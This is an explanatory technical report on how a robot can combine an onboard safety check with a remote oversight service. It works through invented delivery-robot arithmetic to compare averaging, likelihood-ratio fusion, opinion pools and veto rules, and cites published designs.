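# Combining a robot's onboard safety check with a remote oversight service

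## What are the two checks, and why give a robot both?

Runtime safety checking means judging a robot's action before or while the robot carries it out. Robots that move among people plan most of their own movements, and a planner can choose a dangerous one, so engineers put a check between the plan and the motors. Some robots have two checks. The robot computes the local check on board from its own sensors, without a network. The remote service judges the action from outside the robot, and may be a large model in a data centre, a human assistant at a screen, or a model that calls in a human. The two checks work at different speeds and use different information, so they will sometimes disagree, and the designer has to decide in advance which one the robot follows.

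### From planner to motors

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a driveway and its planner, the software that picks the next movement, proposes rolling two metres forward. The local check compares this proposal with the latest sensor readings and returns a verdict, which is either "stop" or "clear", or a score for how likely the proposal is to be unsafe. Meanwhile, the robot may send a camera image or a description of the scene over the network to the remote service, which returns its own verdict some time later. A component called the combiner turns the two verdicts into one decision, and the motors move only on that decision. Some combiners give one check a veto, which lets it stop a proposal regardless of the other's verdict.

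The robot also needs a fallback, which is what it does when it has no usable verdict, such as slowing, stopping or pulling over. Road-vehicle rules call the state in which a fallback ends a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an older edition of the standard vocabulary for driving automation, gives the example of a driverless vehicle that has a system failure in a city centre, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. The wording is changing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving in June 2026. An amendment replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of the draft, according to the regulation database GlobalAutoRegs.

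*NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) describes a research system with unusually explicit rules for how a plan reaches the motors. A language model plans the route, and a smaller model turns instructions into movement. Software around the two grants "motion authority", the permission to move the robot, to at most one thread of the program at a time. It executes a movement only if the requesting thread holds that authority and has the movement on its list of permitted operations, and it checks the current state first. A protective monitor can revoke the authority immediately, even while the language model is still reasoning. Motion resumes only with fresh state data and a new authorisation. The monitor can act this way because the language model takes 3 to 19 seconds per decision, compared with 0.5 to 1 second per step for the movement model, so a stop signal that had to wait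 for the language model could come many seconds too late.

### What each check has to go on

The local check has current data but little computing power. Typical examples in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) are limits on speed and torque, virtual fences that keep a robot inside a permitted area, and monitors that detect faults and trigger a protective response. Most of these rules need little computation because they compare a fresh measurement with a limit, so the check finishes before the robot has moved far.

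A remote service can use a much larger model, or a person, and can draw on context that no single robot holds, such as data from the rest of the fleet. It works from older data, because the image has to travel out and the answer has to travel back. In a review of cloud-assisted machines, Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, express the timing requirement as

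Pr(τ ≤ T) ≥ 1 − ε,

where τ is the total delay from communication and computation, T is the deadline for the decision, and ε is the small share of late answers that the designer will tolerate. Collision avoidance and emergency stops have short deadlines, so Ali and colleagues place them on or near the machine. They give the cloud slower work, such as training models and coordinating fleets, and they advise never letting feedback that comes only from the cloud own a safety-critical decision. That advice is a design judgement drawn from many kinds of system. The reviewed studies report delays and safety measures too inconsistently for Ali and colleagues to compare them numerically.

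The argument for accepting the delay is that some hazards can't be detected from distances and forces. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) distinguish physical safety, which means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states, from semantic safety, which depends on what things are and what people do with them. Their example of a semantic hazard is handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. A laser scanner can locate the child and the berry to the centimetre, but those measurements don't show that the child may choke. Sinha and colleagues add that the two kinds of safety overlap, since a semantic mistake usually ends in physical harm.

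A model that can describe a scene may still judge its safety poorly. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested three vision-language models, which take images and text together, on 34,912 camera frames from 25 recordings of robots moving near people and obstacles. The models had to label each situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. None of the 96 combinations of model, input type and length of visual history recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames. The models did better at early warning, with two configurations giving some warning before 84 of the 86 unsafe events. But no configuration gave more than 19 well-timed warnings, even with a generous five-second window, and most warnings came too early.

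Those figures come from models that were small by data-centre standards, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and had no training for the task. The correct labels were based on contact sensors and distances (for one robot, "unsafe" meant an obstacle closer than 0.35 metres), but Farooq and colleagues did not tell the models the distance limits. The test therefore measured how well general-purpose models recognise the hazards that a laser scanner detects most directly. It is good evidence against using such a model for the local check, but weak evidence about whether a large model can recognise a crime scene.

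### Why keep both

Safety engineers have an older reason for a second check, called defence in depth. They protect a system with several layers so that the failure of one does not lead straight to an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Defense in depth* calls for independent and redundant layers, so that a nuclear plant does not rely exclusively on any one of them, however robust. SEBoK's *Defense in depth (glossary)*, an entry in a systems-engineering handbook, defines the idea more generally as two or more ways to address a single vulnerability.

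The NRC (2016) explains that redundancy and independence are separate requirements. Redundancy means that more than one component performs the same function, as with a second pump. Independence means that whatever disables one component leaves the other working. A robot with two checks has redundancy but may not have independence. If mud covers a camera that both the onboard software and the cloud model rely on, both may approve the same dangerous movement. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or blind spot makes both checks fail at once. AIChE's chemical engineering glossary entry, *common cause failure*, likewise applies the term to any components that fail from a shared cause.

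### Three ways to connect the remote service

How much a remote service can add depends first on which proposed movements it receives. In the most demanding arrangement, it checks every one, so it has a chance to catch any hazard that the local check clears. This adds network traffic and waiting time to every movement, which is tolerable for a decision such as whether to enter a building site but unworkable for steering around a pedestrian. Sinha and colleagues list using language and vision-language models to intervene on candidate actions as an emerging research direction.

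A remote service needs fewer resources if it answers only when asked. Driverless cars use human helpers in this way. As AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* explains, the industry uses "remote assistance" to mean guidance that lets a trip continue when the vehicle meets a situation it wasn't designed to handle, and "remote driving" to mean that a person takes over the driving. The helper can also be a model, as in the HD-Guard design in *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of hazard detection for household robots. A fast model marks each camera frame green, yellow or red. Red triggers an immediate override. Yellow means the scene is ambiguous, so a slower model reasons about it at length and the camera's sampling rate rises from one frame per second to five. If the fast model confidently marks a dangerous scene green, the slower model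 doesn't check it. Sinha and colleagues raise the same concern about robots that ask people for help, since uncertainty alone is unlikely to pick out every dangerous situation. A robot that asks too readily can also overwhelm its operators.

The remote service can also monitor the robot and raise alarms. In this role, it receives a stream of images, usually without the proposals, and intervenes only if something looks wrong. The robot never waits for the service, and the service still sees the scene when the onboard check is confidently wrong. However, the alarm may come after the robot has already made the movement that the alarm is about.

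### Avride's delivery robots

Avride's sidewalk robots deliver restaurant orders, and a remote service monitors them and raises alarms. *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026), an article by the company's head of autonomous delivery, describes how it works. The robot drives itself, using an onboard computer that processes the sensor data and detects cyclists, children, wheelchairs and emergency vehicles. Every few seconds, the robot blurs the faces and licence plates in a camera snapshot and sends the snapshot to the cloud. There, a vision-language model describes the street in the picture and compares the description with a detailed prompt listing the unusual or sensitive situations that matter to Avride. If the scene matches one of them, the model attaches a tag that alerts a human assistant, who can open the live video.

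Nefedov's examples depend on what a scene means. A police officer walking home after a shift and one guarding a crime scene look alike to an object detector, as do wet cement and ordinary grey sidewalk. He insists that the cloud model never steers, because that would make safety depend on delay and connection. Avride's robots move fast enough for delay to matter. They weigh almost 150 pounds (68 kg) and travel at up to 5 mph, according to PhillyVoice's *Robots to invade Center City sidewalks* (2026). At that speed a robot covers about 11 metres in five seconds, the interval Nefedov mentions for the earlier version of the system, which Avride built to pick out rare scenes as training data. A person would need additional time to open the video and understand it.

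All this is the company's own account. Nefedov calls the system "exceptionally accurate" at spotting unusual scenes but doesn't say how many it misses, how many alarms are needless, how quickly assistants respond or which commands they can give. In his one illustrated example, the robot yields to first responders with a gurney while the cloud model flags the scene. Because the onboard software was already yielding correctly, the example shows that the cloud model can detect an unusual scene, but not that it can prevent a mistake. Independent reporting doesn't provide the missing evidence. PhillyVoice's *More food delivery robots* (2026) mentions an Avride robot that bumped into a woman on a Philadelphia sidewalk in May, but not whether the cloud model was monitoring it.

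An Uber manager told PhillyVoice in March that the same robots can also call an Avride supervisor when they are in trouble, and the supervisor intervenes and takes the robot to a secure location. One fleet can thus combine two arrangements, and the boundary between local and remote can also move. Nefedov expects the vision-language model to move onto the robot once models shrink and onboard hardware improves. Coco, another delivery company, has already made a similar change. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that its new robot drives itself with onboard computing, while earlier ones relied on remote human drivers. A vision-language model running on the robot would no longer depend on the network, but it would share a power supply and a computer with the software it is supposed to check.

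### An invented example

Avride gives no error rates, so this report uses an invented delivery robot for the arithmetic throughout. Its planner submits 10,000 proposals, of which 500 are unsafe and 9,500 are safe. A check can err by clearing an unsafe proposal (a missed hazard) or by stopping a safe one (a false stop). The local check misses 20% of the unsafe proposals and stops 5% of the safe ones. The remote service misses 5% and stops 2%.

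| Check | Unsafe, stopped | Unsafe, cleared (missed hazards) | Safe, cleared | Safe, stopped (false stops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local check | 400 | 100 | 9,025 | 475 |
| Remote service | 475 | 25 | 9,310 | 190 |

The example assumes that 5% of proposals are unsafe. This is close to the 4.06% of frames that were unsafe in the recordings of Farooq and colleagues, though a frame is not a proposal, and the share ranged from about 1% to 10% depending on the robot. The example also assumes a remote service that is far better than any model they tested and answers in time. No source here shows that such a service exists.

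Accuracy alone is a misleading way to judge the local check, because a needless pause and a collision count as equally bad. The local check gives the right verdict on 9,425 proposals, or 94.25%. A robot with no check, which clears every proposal, is right on 9,500, or 95%. It scores higher even though the local check prevents 400 unsafe movements.

The cost ratio corrects this. It is the number of false stops that the designer judges to be as bad as one missed hazard. If the ratio is R, the local check's errors are as bad as 100R + 475 false stops, and having no check is as bad as 500R false stops. The local check is therefore worth having when R exceeds 475/400, or about 1.2. At R = 20, the totals are 2,475 for the local check, 10,000 for no check and 690 for the remote service. Testing cannot determine the ratio, because it is a value judgement about injuries, blocked sidewalks and late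 dinners.

The example uses plain "stop" and "clear" verdicts. A check that returns a score of 0.3 offers finer information, provided that the number can be taken at face value. A calibrated score is one that matches frequency: of the proposals scored 0.3, 30% are in fact unsafe. If 200 proposals score 0.3 and 100 of them turn out to be unsafe, the score understates the danger by 0.2. Farooq and colleagues use a related measure, the expected calibration error, for a model's confidence in its own labels. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct labels, and average the gaps with the larger bins counting for more:

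ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N the total. A low value makes a score safer to use in a calculation. It does not make the check sharp, because a check that gave every proposal in the example a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated and could not tell a clear driveway from a child in the robot's path.

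## What happens when the two verdicts are averaged?

Averaging is the most familiar way to combine two opinions, and a combiner needs only one line of code for it. It turns each verdict into a number, multiplies the number by a weight that reflects how far the designer trusts that check, and adds the two results:

score = wL·sL + wR·sR

The score is the weighted average wL·sL + wR·sR, where sL and sR are the verdicts of the local check and the remote service, expressed as numbers, and the weights wL and wR are positive and add up to 1. A yes/no verdict counts as 1 for "stop" and 0 for "clear", while a graded verdict is already a number between 0 and 1. The robot stops if the score reaches a threshold, often 0.5, and otherwise carries out the proposal.

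Networks of radar stations or wireless sensors also have to merge several findings into one decision, and engineers worked on this problem long before robots had cloud services. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and separates "hard" reports, which are bare decisions, from "soft" reports, which carry finer information. Sensors with little power or bandwidth do better to send decisions than raw measurements. Averaging a robot's two verdicts works very differently depending on whether they are hard or soft.

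### Six rules for two yes/no verdicts

With two yes/no verdicts, the formula can produce only four scores: 0 if both checks clear the proposal, wL if only the local check stops it, wR if only the remote service does, and 1 if both do. Suppose the designer trusts the remote service more and sets wL to 0.3 and wR to 0.7, with a threshold of 0.5. A "stop" from the local check alone scores 0.3, and the robot drives on. A "stop" from the remote service alone scores 0.7, and the robot halts. The local check therefore has no effect on any decision.

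Moving the threshold changes the rule. At 0.3, either check can stop the robot, and at 0.8, both verdicts must be stop. At 0, the robot always stops, and above 1, it never does. If the designer swaps the weights and returns the threshold to 0.5, the local check alone determines whether the robot stops, as the remote service did before the swap. A weighted average of two yes/no verdicts can produce only these six rules.

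That restriction excludes little of value. It rules out ten of the sixteen possible rules, and under each of those ten, a check could release the robot by changing its verdict from "clear" to "stop". One of them halts the robot only when the checks disagree. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, show that the best rule never has this defect when the sensors' errors are independent. Larger networks have many more rules that avoid it, 168 for four sensors and 7,581 for five, but a weighted average can produce only some of those.

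The invented delivery robot makes 500 unsafe and 9,500 safe proposals. The local check misses 20% of the hazards and the remote service misses 5%, so if their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard in 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of unsafe proposals, or 5 cases. A safe proposal passes both checks with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so if either check can stop the robot, 6.9% of safe proposals lead to a false stop.

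| Rule | Missed hazards | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0 | 9,500 |
| Either can stop | 5 | about 656 |
| Remote service decides | 25 | 190 |
| Local check decides | 100 | 475 |
| Both must say stop | 120 | about 10 |
| Never stop | 500 | 0 |

Adjusting the weights either leaves the robot's decisions unchanged or switches it abruptly from one row to another. Weights of 0.49 and 0.51 give the same decisions as 0.3 and 0.7, because the remote service still decides alone. At exactly 0.5 and 0.5, the robot switches to "either can stop". The formula above requires the score only to reach the threshold. If the programmer has written that the score must exceed it, equal weights produce "both must say stop" instead, and this one-character difference in the code raises the number of missed hazards from 5 to 120. A designer who wants one of these rules is safer naming it in the software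 than relying on a pair of weights to produce it.

The table assumes that each check's error rates are fixed, but a designer who controls the checks can do better by tuning them to suit the rule. For example, under "either can stop", a less sensitive local check would cause fewer false stops, and the remote service would have to catch some of the hazards it missed. Viswanathan and Varshney explain that the best setting for each sensor depends on the combining rule and on the other sensors' settings. Finding all the best settings together takes a lot of computation, even when the sensors' errors are independent.

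### Graded scores with random errors

Graded scores give averaging more information than yes-or-no verdicts do. Averaging helps most when both checks estimate the same quantity and their errors are random and unrelated, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Suppose the robot proposes to pass a cyclist, and both checks estimate the risk of a collision. The local check uses a fresh laser scan, and its scores scatter around the true risk with a standard deviation of 0.1. The remote service uses an older image, and its scores scatter by 0.2. If the local check has weight w, the variance of the average, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

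w²·0.1² + (1 − w)²·0.2²

The variance of the weighted average is smallest when each weight is proportional to one divided by that check's variance. The local check's variance is 0.01 and the remote service's is 0.04, so the weights are in the ratio 100 to 25, or 0.8 for the local check and 0.2 for the remote service. The average then has a standard deviation of about 0.089, which is 11% lower than the local check's alone.

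Equal weights give a spread of 0.112, which is worse than the 0.100 from the onboard check alone. Equal weights improve on the better check only if the noisier check's spread is less than about 1.7 times as large. Swapping the right weights by mistake gives 0.161. In this case, the right weights reduce the spread by 0.011 compared with the onboard check alone and the swapped weights increase it by 0.061, so weights based on a few days of test data could easily do more harm than good.

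Forecasters nevertheless have a good record with plain averages. Clemen's review *Combining forecasts* (1989) concludes that combining several forecasts can improve accuracy substantially, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes an earlier finding that simple averages seem to do as well as "fancier combining methods", or better. The cyclist example shows why a robot designer can't assume the same will hold for the robot. An equal average suits sources of similar accuracy, but a laser-based check and a remote language model may differ greatly in accuracy, and which one is more accurate may depend on the hazard.

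### When one check has decisive evidence

Random noise is also the wrong description of many disagreements. Suppose a child steps in front of the robot. The local check measures an obstacle 30 centimetres ahead and returns 1.0. The remote service is still judging an image from before the child appeared, and it returns 0.1. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the score is

0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

The average is below 0.5, so the robot proceeds. With these weights, even if the local check were certain of danger, the robot would stop only if the remote service returned about 0.29 or more. The formula treats the remote service's 0.1 as a noisy estimate of the danger to the child, but it was a reasonable answer about an empty driveway.

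Giving the local check more weight can make the robot miss hazards that only the remote service recognises. With weights of 0.8 for the local check and 0.2 for the remote service, the average is 0.82 and the robot stops for the child. But suppose the remote service recognises wet cement and returns 1.0, while the local check measures flat, unobstructed ground and returns 0.1. The average is then 0.28, and the robot drives into the cement.

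A fully certain stop verdict from either check guarantees a stop only if the threshold is no higher than the smaller weight. This is the same condition that made "either can stop" the rule for yes/no verdicts. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the designer would have to lower the threshold to 0.2 to get this guarantee. The robot would then also halt whenever both checks returned only 0.2, so it would stop much more often in ordinary cases.

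Averaging also discards information. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the case with the child scores 0.37. So does a proposal that the local check scores at 0.3 and the remote service at 0.4, which may involve nothing worse than a bumpy kerb. Any later rule that uses only the combined score has to treat the two cases alike.

### Weighting verdicts by likelihood

The likelihood-ratio rule starts from a different quantity, which is how much more often a verdict occurs with unsafe proposals than with safe ones. Chair and Varshney derived it for yes/no decisions in 1986. It works with odds, meaning the number of unsafe proposals for each safe one, and multiplies them by a factor for each verdict:

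odds after both verdicts = odds before × local factor × remote factor

In the example, the odds that a proposal is unsafe are 500 to 9,500, or 1/19, before any check. The local check returns "stop" for 80% of unsafe proposals and 5% of safe ones, so a "stop" multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16. A "clear" multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. For the remote service, a "stop" multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 and a "clear" by 0.05/0.98, or about 0.051.

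Suppose the local check returns "stop" and the remote service returns "clear". The odds that the proposal is unsafe become 1/19 × 16 × 0.051, or about 0.043, so 4.1% of such proposals are unsafe. This is slightly lower than the 5% that were unsafe before either check ran. If the local check returns "clear" and the remote service returns "stop", the odds are about 0.53, and 34% of the proposals are unsafe. The odds at which the robot stops depend on the cost ratio.

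Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the rule becomes a weighted sum of the yes/no verdicts. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) gives the weight of each check as

weight = ln[(1 − m)(1 − f) / (m·f)]

where m is the share of unsafe proposals that the check misses and f is the share of safe ones that it stops. The local check's weight is ln 76, or 4.33, and the remote service's is ln 931, or 6.84. Scaled to add up to 1, they are 0.39 and 0.61.

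The result is still a kind of average, and *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* describes it as one, but the derivation adds a reason for the weights and the threshold. The threshold depends on both the cost ratio and how common unsafe proposals are, and the derivation gives no reason to set it at 0.5. Outside a school, for example, 20% of the robot's proposals might be unsafe. If the checks' error rates stayed the same, the weights would not change, but a "stop" from the remote service alone would mean a 71% chance of danger, up from 34%.

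For two yes/no verdicts, the likelihood-ratio rule can only select one of the six rules in the table. With these error rates, it never selects the rule that lets the local check decide alone, so that rule is never the best, however the two kinds of error are weighted. The odds are lowest when both checks return "clear", higher when only the local check returns "stop", higher still when only the remote service does, and highest when both do. Any threshold low enough for a "stop" from the local check alone to stop the robot therefore also lets a "stop" from the remote service alone do so.

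The derivation assumes fixed checks, independent errors and known error rates. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the rule to dependent errors, but the designer must then also know how strongly the errors correlate. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* points out that even the error rates may be unavailable in practice. Its method estimates each detector's rates by counting how often that detector agrees with the combined decision of the others, using the decisions the method classes as reliable.

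With only two checks, each can be judged only against the other, and the resulting counts can be badly wrong. In the delivery example, the remote service returns "stop" 665 times, and 190 of those are false stops. Treating all 665 as real hazards makes the local check appear to miss 41% of hazards, when it actually misses 20%. The designer needs an independent source of truth, such as people reviewing a sample of proposals.

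A robot can also weigh the remote verdict against its own sensor readings before deciding, instead of combining two finished verdicts. A borderline laser reading could then lead to a stop if the remote service has already raised an alarm. Viswanathan and Varshney prove that for two detectors, the best chain, in which one detector passes its decision to the other, does at least as well as the best combiner. The advantage holds only while the link works, and they warn that delays accumulate along a chain and that a broken link degrades it considerably.

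### Pooling probabilities

Statisticians have a parallel literature on experts who give probabilities, which Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed and classified. Its name for a weighted average of probabilities is the linear opinion pool. The main alternative, the logarithmic pool, averages the logarithms of the odds. For two scores p₁ and p₂ with weights w₁ and w₂,

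linear: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

logarithmic: p/(1 − p) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × [p₂/(1 − p₂)]^w₂

The logarithmic pool gives more influence to a score close to 0 or 1. Suppose the remote service still returns 0.1 for the child in the driveway, and the weights are 0.3 for the local check and 0.7 for the remote service. If the local check returns 0.99, the linear pool gives 0.37 and the logarithmic pool 0.46, so the robot drives on in both cases. If the local check returns 0.999, the linear pool still gives 0.37, but the logarithmic pool gives 0.63 and the robot stops. This sensitivity is dangerous when either check returns exactly 0, because the logarithmic pool then gives 0 even if the other check returns 0.999. Programmers therefore have to keep scores slightly above 0 and below 1.

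Neither pool does justice to agreement. If both checks return 0.9 and the weights add up to 1, both pools return 0.9. But two independent pieces of evidence pointing the same way should leave the robot more certain than one. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* contrasts the linear pool with a procedure that the article calls supra-Bayesian, in which a decision maker treats the experts' opinions as data and updates a prior belief. For two calibrated scores with independent errors, the update is

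combined odds = odds from score 1 × odds from score 2 / odds before either check

The product of the two scores' odds has to be divided by the odds that a proposal was safe before either check, because each score already includes those prior odds and multiplying alone would count them twice. If safe and unsafe proposals are equally common, the prior odds are 1. Two scores of 0.9, each equal to odds of 9, then give combined odds of 9 × 9 = 81, a probability of 0.988.

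The difference matters most for scores that look harmless. In the delivery example, where 5% of proposals are unsafe, two independent scores of 0.3 imply a 78% chance of danger. Their average is 0.3 whatever the weights, so a robot with a threshold of 0.5 would carry out the proposal. The chance of danger is so high because each check separately put the risk at six times the usual rate. If half of all proposals were unsafe, a score of 0.3 would suggest a safer proposal than usual, and two of them would imply only a 16% chance of danger. The average is the same in both cases because its formula does not include the usual rate.

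Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved more generally that any weighted average of two distinct, calibrated forecasts that gives weight to both is uncalibrated and less sharp than it should be. In the delivery example, the local check stops 875 proposals, of which 400 are unsafe, so a calibrated score for its "stop" is 0.457. The score for its "clear" is 0.011. The remote service's corresponding scores are 0.714 and 0.003. Averaging the two sets of scores with equal weights gives the following, with expected counts per 10,000 proposals.

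| Verdicts | Proposals | Average score | Share actually unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say stop | 389.5 | 0.586 | 0.976 |
| Only the remote service says stop | 275.5 | 0.363 | 0.345 |
| Only the local check says stop | 485.5 | 0.230 | 0.041 |
| Both say clear | 8,849.5 | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

The average is too moderate at both extremes. It puts the danger at only 0.586 for proposals that are almost certainly unsafe, and it overstates the danger about twelvefold when both checks return "clear". It is also more than five times too high when only the local check returns "stop".

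Ranjan and Gneiting propose recalibrating the average by passing it through a curve fitted to past results. That would work for this table, because the average puts the four rows in the right order and a curve can correct the numbers. But it would not separate the child from the bumpy kerb, because both have the same average.

### Scores on different scales

Those calculations use calibrated scores. Without calibration, a score of 0.5 can stand for different levels of danger in the two checks, so the average may have no definite meaning.

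For example, the local check might give proposal A a danger score of 0.5 and proposal B a score of 0.1, while the remote service gives them 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the averages are 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B, so A looks more dangerous. If an engineer then changes the local check to report the square of its old score, it still ranks every proposal in the same order, and with a squared threshold it would make the same decisions on its own. But the averages become 0.275 for A and 0.305 for B, so B now looks more dangerous, even though the street and the sensors haven't changed.

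Calibration removes this freedom by fixing what the numbers mean, so the engineer can't square a calibrated score without making it wrong. An engineer with an uncalibrated check can collect past proposals, find what share were unsafe at each score, and replace each score with that share. The engineer must repeat this when the model, the camera or the neighbourhood changes. Abdelkader and colleagues list calibrating uncertainty as an open problem for learned methods of combining decisions.

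The two scales can even run in opposite directions. In *LEASH* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language-model planner, a higher score means greater safety. Averaging such a score with an ordinary risk score, where higher means more dangerous, would make serious alarms from the two checks cancel each other out.

### What robot designers do instead

A search of robotics preprints found no robot that averages a local safety verdict with a remote one, so there are no test results to compare with the arithmetic. A company could use such a rule without publishing it.

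The nearest published case averages movement commands rather than verdicts. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a robot that a distant operator drives with a joypad while an onboard module steers around obstacles. The software gives equal weight to the operator's forward speed and the module's, a setting the designers chose by rule of thumb. If the operator's command is one metre per second and the module's is zero, the formula gives half a metre per second, so the robot does not stop.

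Averaging two safe movements can also produce an unsafe one, as *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out. For example, a robot can pass a lamp post safely on the left or the right, but the average of the two paths runs into the post. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK* (2026) reports that linear blending is still one of the most widely used ways to share control, but finds it prone to failure in cluttered scenes.

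Some robots average risk scores from a single source. In *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026), a language model scores each instruction for ambiguity, mentions of things that aren't on the robot's map, and contradictions with the map. The software then calculates the overall risk as a weighted sum of the three scores. This can dilute decisive evidence too. With equal weights, an instruction to fetch an object that certainly doesn't exist would have an overall risk of only 0.33 if the other two scores were zero.

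A design with a strict safety rule may use the weighted sum only to choose among permitted actions. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a learned model scores each candidate action on its predicted progress, its chances of collision, of getting stuck and of failing, the model's uncertainty, and the effort of the movement. The weighted sum of these scores ranks the candidates. A separate safety shield then removes the ones it rejects, and the robot takes the highest-ranked action that remains. The sum can therefore trade speed against smoothness, but a rejected action never runs, however good its score.

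Other designs apply a threshold to each score first, then combine the results using the yes/no rules. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses two detectors to watch a robot for signs of task failure. One reliably detects many failures, including those with dangerous behaviour, and the other can react before the robot moves erratically. The system raises an alert if either score reaches its threshold, which the designers set from calibration data. The scores don't need a common scale because the software never adds them.

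*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a system that raises an alarm only when both of its stages flag a problem. A statistical detector flags anything unusual, and a vision-language model then judges whether it is a real failure, such as a dropped soldering iron, or something harmless, such as a person walking in the background. In the paper's illustrated soldering run, the second stage reduced false alarms. The delivery table shows the risk of this arrangement, since a vision-language model that dismisses a real failure cancels a correct alarm.

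*LEASH* has three gates that check a task at different moments, and each can block on its own score. The action gate checks a movement before the robot begins it. The commit gate checks again before a step such as letting go of an object, because the release may have become unsafe in the meantime. Averaging those two scores would let an earlier approval offset a later warning about a scene that has changed.

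A robot can also choose one of the two verdicts each time instead of averaging them. *Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) pairs a vision-language model, which checks whether each action had the expected conditions and effects, with a statistical detector that tracks the robot's motion and forces. The software follows whichever detector is more confident in the current situation. This avoids diluting a decisive verdict, but only if the two confidence values are comparable. If one detector were habitually overconfident, the software would follow it in most disagreements, including those in which it was wrong.

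## When should the more trusted check decide alone?

Whether the remote service should decide every disagreement alone depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than a false stop. This is true even in the invented example, where the remote service misses fewer hazards than the local check and causes fewer false stops.

### How the cost ratio selects the rule

The two verdicts sort the 10,000 proposals into four groups. If the robot stops for every proposal in a group, it avoids all the unsafe ones and makes a false stop for each safe one. Stopping for the group is worthwhile when

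R × (unsafe proposals in the group) > (safe proposals in the group)

where R is the cost ratio. Dividing the safe proposals by the unsafe ones gives each group's break-even ratio. As in the earlier tables, the counts assume that the checks err independently.

| Verdicts | Unsafe | Safe | Stop if R exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say stop | 380 | 9.5 | 0.025 |
| Only the remote service says stop | 95 | 180.5 | 1.9 |
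| Only the local check says stop | 20 | 465.5 | about 23 |
| Both say clear | 5 | 8,844.5 | about 1,769 |

Each time R passes a break-even ratio, the robot should stop for one more group, and the best rule changes:

- Below 0.025, the robot should never stop.
- From 0.025 to 1.9, it should stop only if both checks say stop.
- From 1.9 to about 23, it should also stop when only the remote service says stop. Its decision then always matches the remote verdict, so the remote service decides alone.
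- From about 23 to 1,769, either check should be able to stop it.
- Above 1,769, it should not move at all on the strength of these two checks.

Suppose the main hazard is wet cement, and the designer judges a ruined pavement to be as bad as 10 false stops. If the remote service decides alone, the total harm is equivalent to 25 × 10 + 190 = 440 false stops, compared with about 706 if either check can stop the robot. If the main hazard is instead hitting a child, and the designer sets the ratio at 500, the totals are 12,690 for the remote service alone and about 3,156 for the either-can-stop rule. The better rule changes even though the checks are as trustworthy as before, so trust determines only which check the robot should follow if it must follow just one.

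A designer who is unsure of the ratio R has reason to grant the onboard check a veto, because wrongly withholding it can do much more harm than wrongly granting it. Letting the onboard check veto proposals as well as the remote service prevents 20 missed hazards and adds 465.5 false stops. An unnecessary veto therefore causes a net loss of at most 465.5 false stops, or about 5% of the safe proposals. Leaving out a veto that the robot needed causes a loss equivalent to 20R − 465.5 false stops, which is about 1,535 at a ratio of 100 and 19,535 at a ratio of 1,000.

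Near the school, where 20% of proposals are unsafe, every break-even ratio is 4.75 times lower, so the local check should have a veto at any ratio above 4.9. A robot with a ratio of 20 should follow the remote service alone on ordinary streets, but near the school it should let either check stop it.

### When one judge outweighs the rest

Economists have studied the same problem for groups of people. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush considered a group whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to identify the right choice, such as the heads of a firm's three departments. If a member is right with probability p, the best rule gives that member's vote the weight

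w = ln[p / (1 − p)]

and follows the side with the larger total. One member should decide alone when

w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + … + wₙ

because the others can't outvote that member even if they all agree.

A check that is right 95% of the time has a weight of ln 19, or 2.94, and one that is right 85% of the time has a weight of 1.73. If the two disagree, the better check is right in 77% of cases, so the robot should follow it. Two checks of 85% accuracy have a combined weight of 3.47. If both disagree with the better check, the better check is right in 37% of cases, so the robot should follow the other two. The better check would need an accuracy of about 97% to outweigh them.

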